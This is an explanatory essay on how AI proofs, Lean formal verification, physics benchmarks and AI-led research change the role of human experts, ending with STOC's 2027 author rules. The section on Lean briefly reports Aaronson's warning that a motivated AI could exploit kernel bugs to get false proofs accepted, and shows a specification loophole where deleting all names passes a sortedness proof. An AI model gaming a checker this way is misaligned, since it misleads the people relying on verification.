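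One of the results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had worked on since about 2009. It concerns large systems of simple equations, 99% of which can be satisfied at once. According to the theorem, finding values that satisfy even 1% of the equations is NP-hard, which means no fast method exists unless one also exists for a huge class of other difficult problems.

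In November, AI also proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson had helped to pose in 2009 (Aaronson, 2026, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The next day, OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two large grids of numbers, a question open since the late 1960s.

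People still chose these problems and started the models. But choosing a well-known open problem takes little skill, since mathematicians have already written it down. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that for some of the problems agents solved in 2026, the people who wrote the prompts had no formal mathematical expertise.

### How automatic checking replaces the expert's eye

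A beginner can't tell whether a 200-page proof is right, so specialists would normally have to read it. According to Anthropic, the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months of careful work to check.

Lean, a proof-checking language, can do most of that job. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and earlier steps, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. The whole proof fails if there is a single gap.

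The record so far favours this method. In OpenAI's release, 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates. The day after the release, the company withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by late November, several AI results without a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, but none with a certificate had.

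An expert still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because the kernel checks only that the proof establishes that statement, not that the statement says what people meant. Fortunately, a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. One of OpenAI's October results, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page proof and a nine-line formal statement that uses Lean's standard definition of the function involved. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for cheating. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

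In software, the statement being proved can leave out a requirement. Suppose a programmer asks AI for a program that sorts a list of names, together with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name passes, because an empty list is in order. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input. A person still has to notice that omission, even though a computer can check the proof.

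Lean itself could also be wrong. Past errors in its kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such errors. He saw no sign that this was happening with the Riemann hypothesis.

Formal proof used to be too laborious for most purposes. Epoch AI reports that one AI-written proof in geometry took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines. No person would write or read that much, but AI can write it and Lean's kernel can check it.

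The same is becoming true of software. In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal proof into mainstream programming (Willison, 2025). In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying one operating system kernel by hand once took 20 person-years. Category Labs, which builds the Monad blockchain, reports that its proofs exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed in review.

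But each proof covers only the property somebody chose. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't show whether the programs do anything useful.

### Physics calculations with known answers

Most work in physics can't be checked with an equivalent of Lean, so Chandra and colleagues tested agents on 50 unpublished research problems from specialists who already knew the answers. The problems came from fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert in the relevant field could typically solve one in about a day or less, but physicists from neighbouring fields would need much longer, and no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection.

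| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The agents received no hints, so nobody's skill at directing them affected the scores. GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem. The only problem it missed with web access was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other agents solved it either.

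The problems took a lot of expertise to write. One asks, in two terse sentences, about a black hole in a space with an unusual shape, and only someone who knows recent work in the field would understand the question. Another began as a general request for a formula, and the researchers had to add numerical values before a computer could mark the answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches such a calculation only after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something that can be calculated.

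A physicist with a new problem also has no known answer to check an AI agent's result against. If the agent is right 49 times out of 50, she can rely on it for a rough estimate, but she will want to know that a result is correct before she bases two years of work on it.

### Where people still steer

AI research is a less tidy test, because much of it has neither a formal statement nor a known answer. In a November 2026 report, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete tasks without human intervention. The share is far higher for checking training runs than for complex programming. It also depends on the length of the task, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

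| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March 2026 | Completed unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks changed between March and October, so part of the increase may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. If so, their expertise contributed to the increase even though the AI did the tasks without them.

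A success rate of 46% also leaves the researcher with a lot of work. If she hands over ten tasks of two to four hours, she can expect four or five to succeed, and she has to find out which ones. If a project needs three such tasks in a row and each succeeds or fails independently, the agents will complete all three without help only about 10% of the time.

OpenAI's researchers now manage a lot of this work at once. Each researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at the same time. The researchers interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's agent, had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the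 human advantage in ideas would last.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer had only that decision left to make, but a bad one could have broken the pipeline again.

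Google DeepMind's figures suggest more human involvement. AI wrote most of the company's production code in October 2026, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). "Steer" could cover anything from a one-line correction to a detailed design, so the figure doesn't measure how much those people had to know. It is consistent with the Claude Code records, in which people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the others.

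The October report found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He may have had newer evidence, or he may have used the term loosely for AI that helps people build the next model, in which case people could still be steering most of the changes.

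### Does an expert improve on AI alone?

Experiments have not shown that an expert and AI together generally do better than either alone, though people who keep an expert in charge usually assume so. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, all from before mid-2023. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The losses came mainly from decisions, such as whether a review is fake, while tasks that involved creating something went better.

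Two randomized trials with American doctors did not show that doctors improved on GPT-4's own answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written its prompts with care, so part of its lead may reflect their skill. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 doctors on how to treat patients, which involves more weighing of risks and preferences than diagnosis does. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Both trials used a model that is now very old, and their written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns by examining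 someone.

A good reviewer can lower the accuracy of a very accurate AI system's answers. Suppose an expert reviews every answer, corrects half of the system's mistakes, and wrongly overrules 3% of its correct answers. If the system is right with probability *a*, the final answer is right with probability 0.97*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*).

| AI alone | AI with the expert's review | Change in percentage points |
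|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82.9% | +12.9 |
| 90% | 92.3% | +2.3 |
| 98% | 96.1% | −1.9 |

The expert is equally good in each row. But as the system improves, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers that she might wrongly change. Her review stops helping when the system is right about 94% of the time. The table probably overstates how much she helps, too, because a better system's mistakes are harder to see. Chandra and colleagues describe the errors that Claude Opus 5.5 made with web access as subtle, while some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert.

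Their physicists first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then looked again and found the errors in their own solutions. If they had overruled the agent, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. Instead, they took the disagreement as a reason to check both solutions and ended up with better answers than they started with. Lean makes such disputes easier to settle, since nobody has to weigh an expert's doubts against a proof that the kernel has accepted.

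### What is left for the expert?

One common view is that expertise shifts to choosing problems and judging results. Chandra and colleagues' own experience supports this view. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents focused on details that a physicist might find dull. The agents were also poor at giving up on a problem that was too hard and finding an easier one that was just as interesting. Agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* points out that in mathematics, too, answering a well-defined question is only part of research.

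These are impressions, which Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify. OpenAI's researchers already give Codex some credit for important ideas, so AI may also become good at choosing problems. The view is stronger where the choice depends on what somebody wants. However good AI becomes at contracts, the landlord still has to decide how long she wants a tenant, though she doesn't need to be an expert to do that.

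A harsher view is that expertise matters only while AI is unreliable. Recent results in mathematics strongly support this view. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), published on 7 October, Aaronson took some comfort in the problems that OpenAI's model had not solved. Less than seven weeks later, AI had proved both the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, but Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected it to be much easier than P ≠ NP itself.

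But reliability is easiest to achieve and confirm in mathematics, because the model and anyone else can use the kernel to check whether a proof is finished. A consultant's advice or a plan for a clinical trial has no such test, so people may need experts to judge whether AI has become reliable enough to work without them. This view also doesn't address who should understand the result.

Some people think expertise will remain necessary for understanding and responsibility, even if AI never makes a mistake. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Moshkovitz found it so badly written that she could not read it without AI. The proof depended on a new construction that she called "alien craziness". She then spent about three weeks studying the proof with GPT-6 Astra and with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. By the end of October she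 had given two talks on how it worked and identified a couple of ingredients that could be useful elsewhere.

Her work lets other researchers build on the theorem's ideas, though the theorem was true without it. Aaronson expects that people who understood all 372 of OpenAI's papers would find new uses for them, some practical, though he adds that people could leave this to AI as well. When one of Anthropic's models supplied the main idea for faster solutions to two classic computing problems, the company paid two experts, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, to write up the result so that others could follow it.

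### A conference that requires authors to understand their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned this concern into rules. AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The committee feared a flood of papers, and talks by people who could not answer basic questions about their own work. For its 2027 meeting it introduced several experimental rules:

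- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, give their names and take full responsibility for the contents.
- Submissions are public from the start.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose substantial use. Reviewers remain responsible for their decisions.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the paper, its main ideas and why they matter.

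The most unusual requirement is the video, in which an author has to appear and give the talk, though AI may help prepare the slides. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. A paper with a correct, Lean-certified proof of an important theorem could therefore be rejected because its author can't explain it.

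The rule makes sense because STOC is a place for researchers to learn from each other as well as a collection of true theorems, and an author who can't explain a proof is of little use for that learning. The rule makes expertise a condition of taking part, whether or not that expertise improved the paper. An engineer who needs to know whether a program is safe, however, might reasonably care only about the proof.

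Submissions rose despite the rules. The two previous meetings drew about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but the public list shows 1,665 papers at STOC. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and with so many papers they may watch only the videos for papers that make them suspicious. An author could also have AI write a good talk and memorize it. Live questions would quickly expose this, but reviewers can't question a recording.
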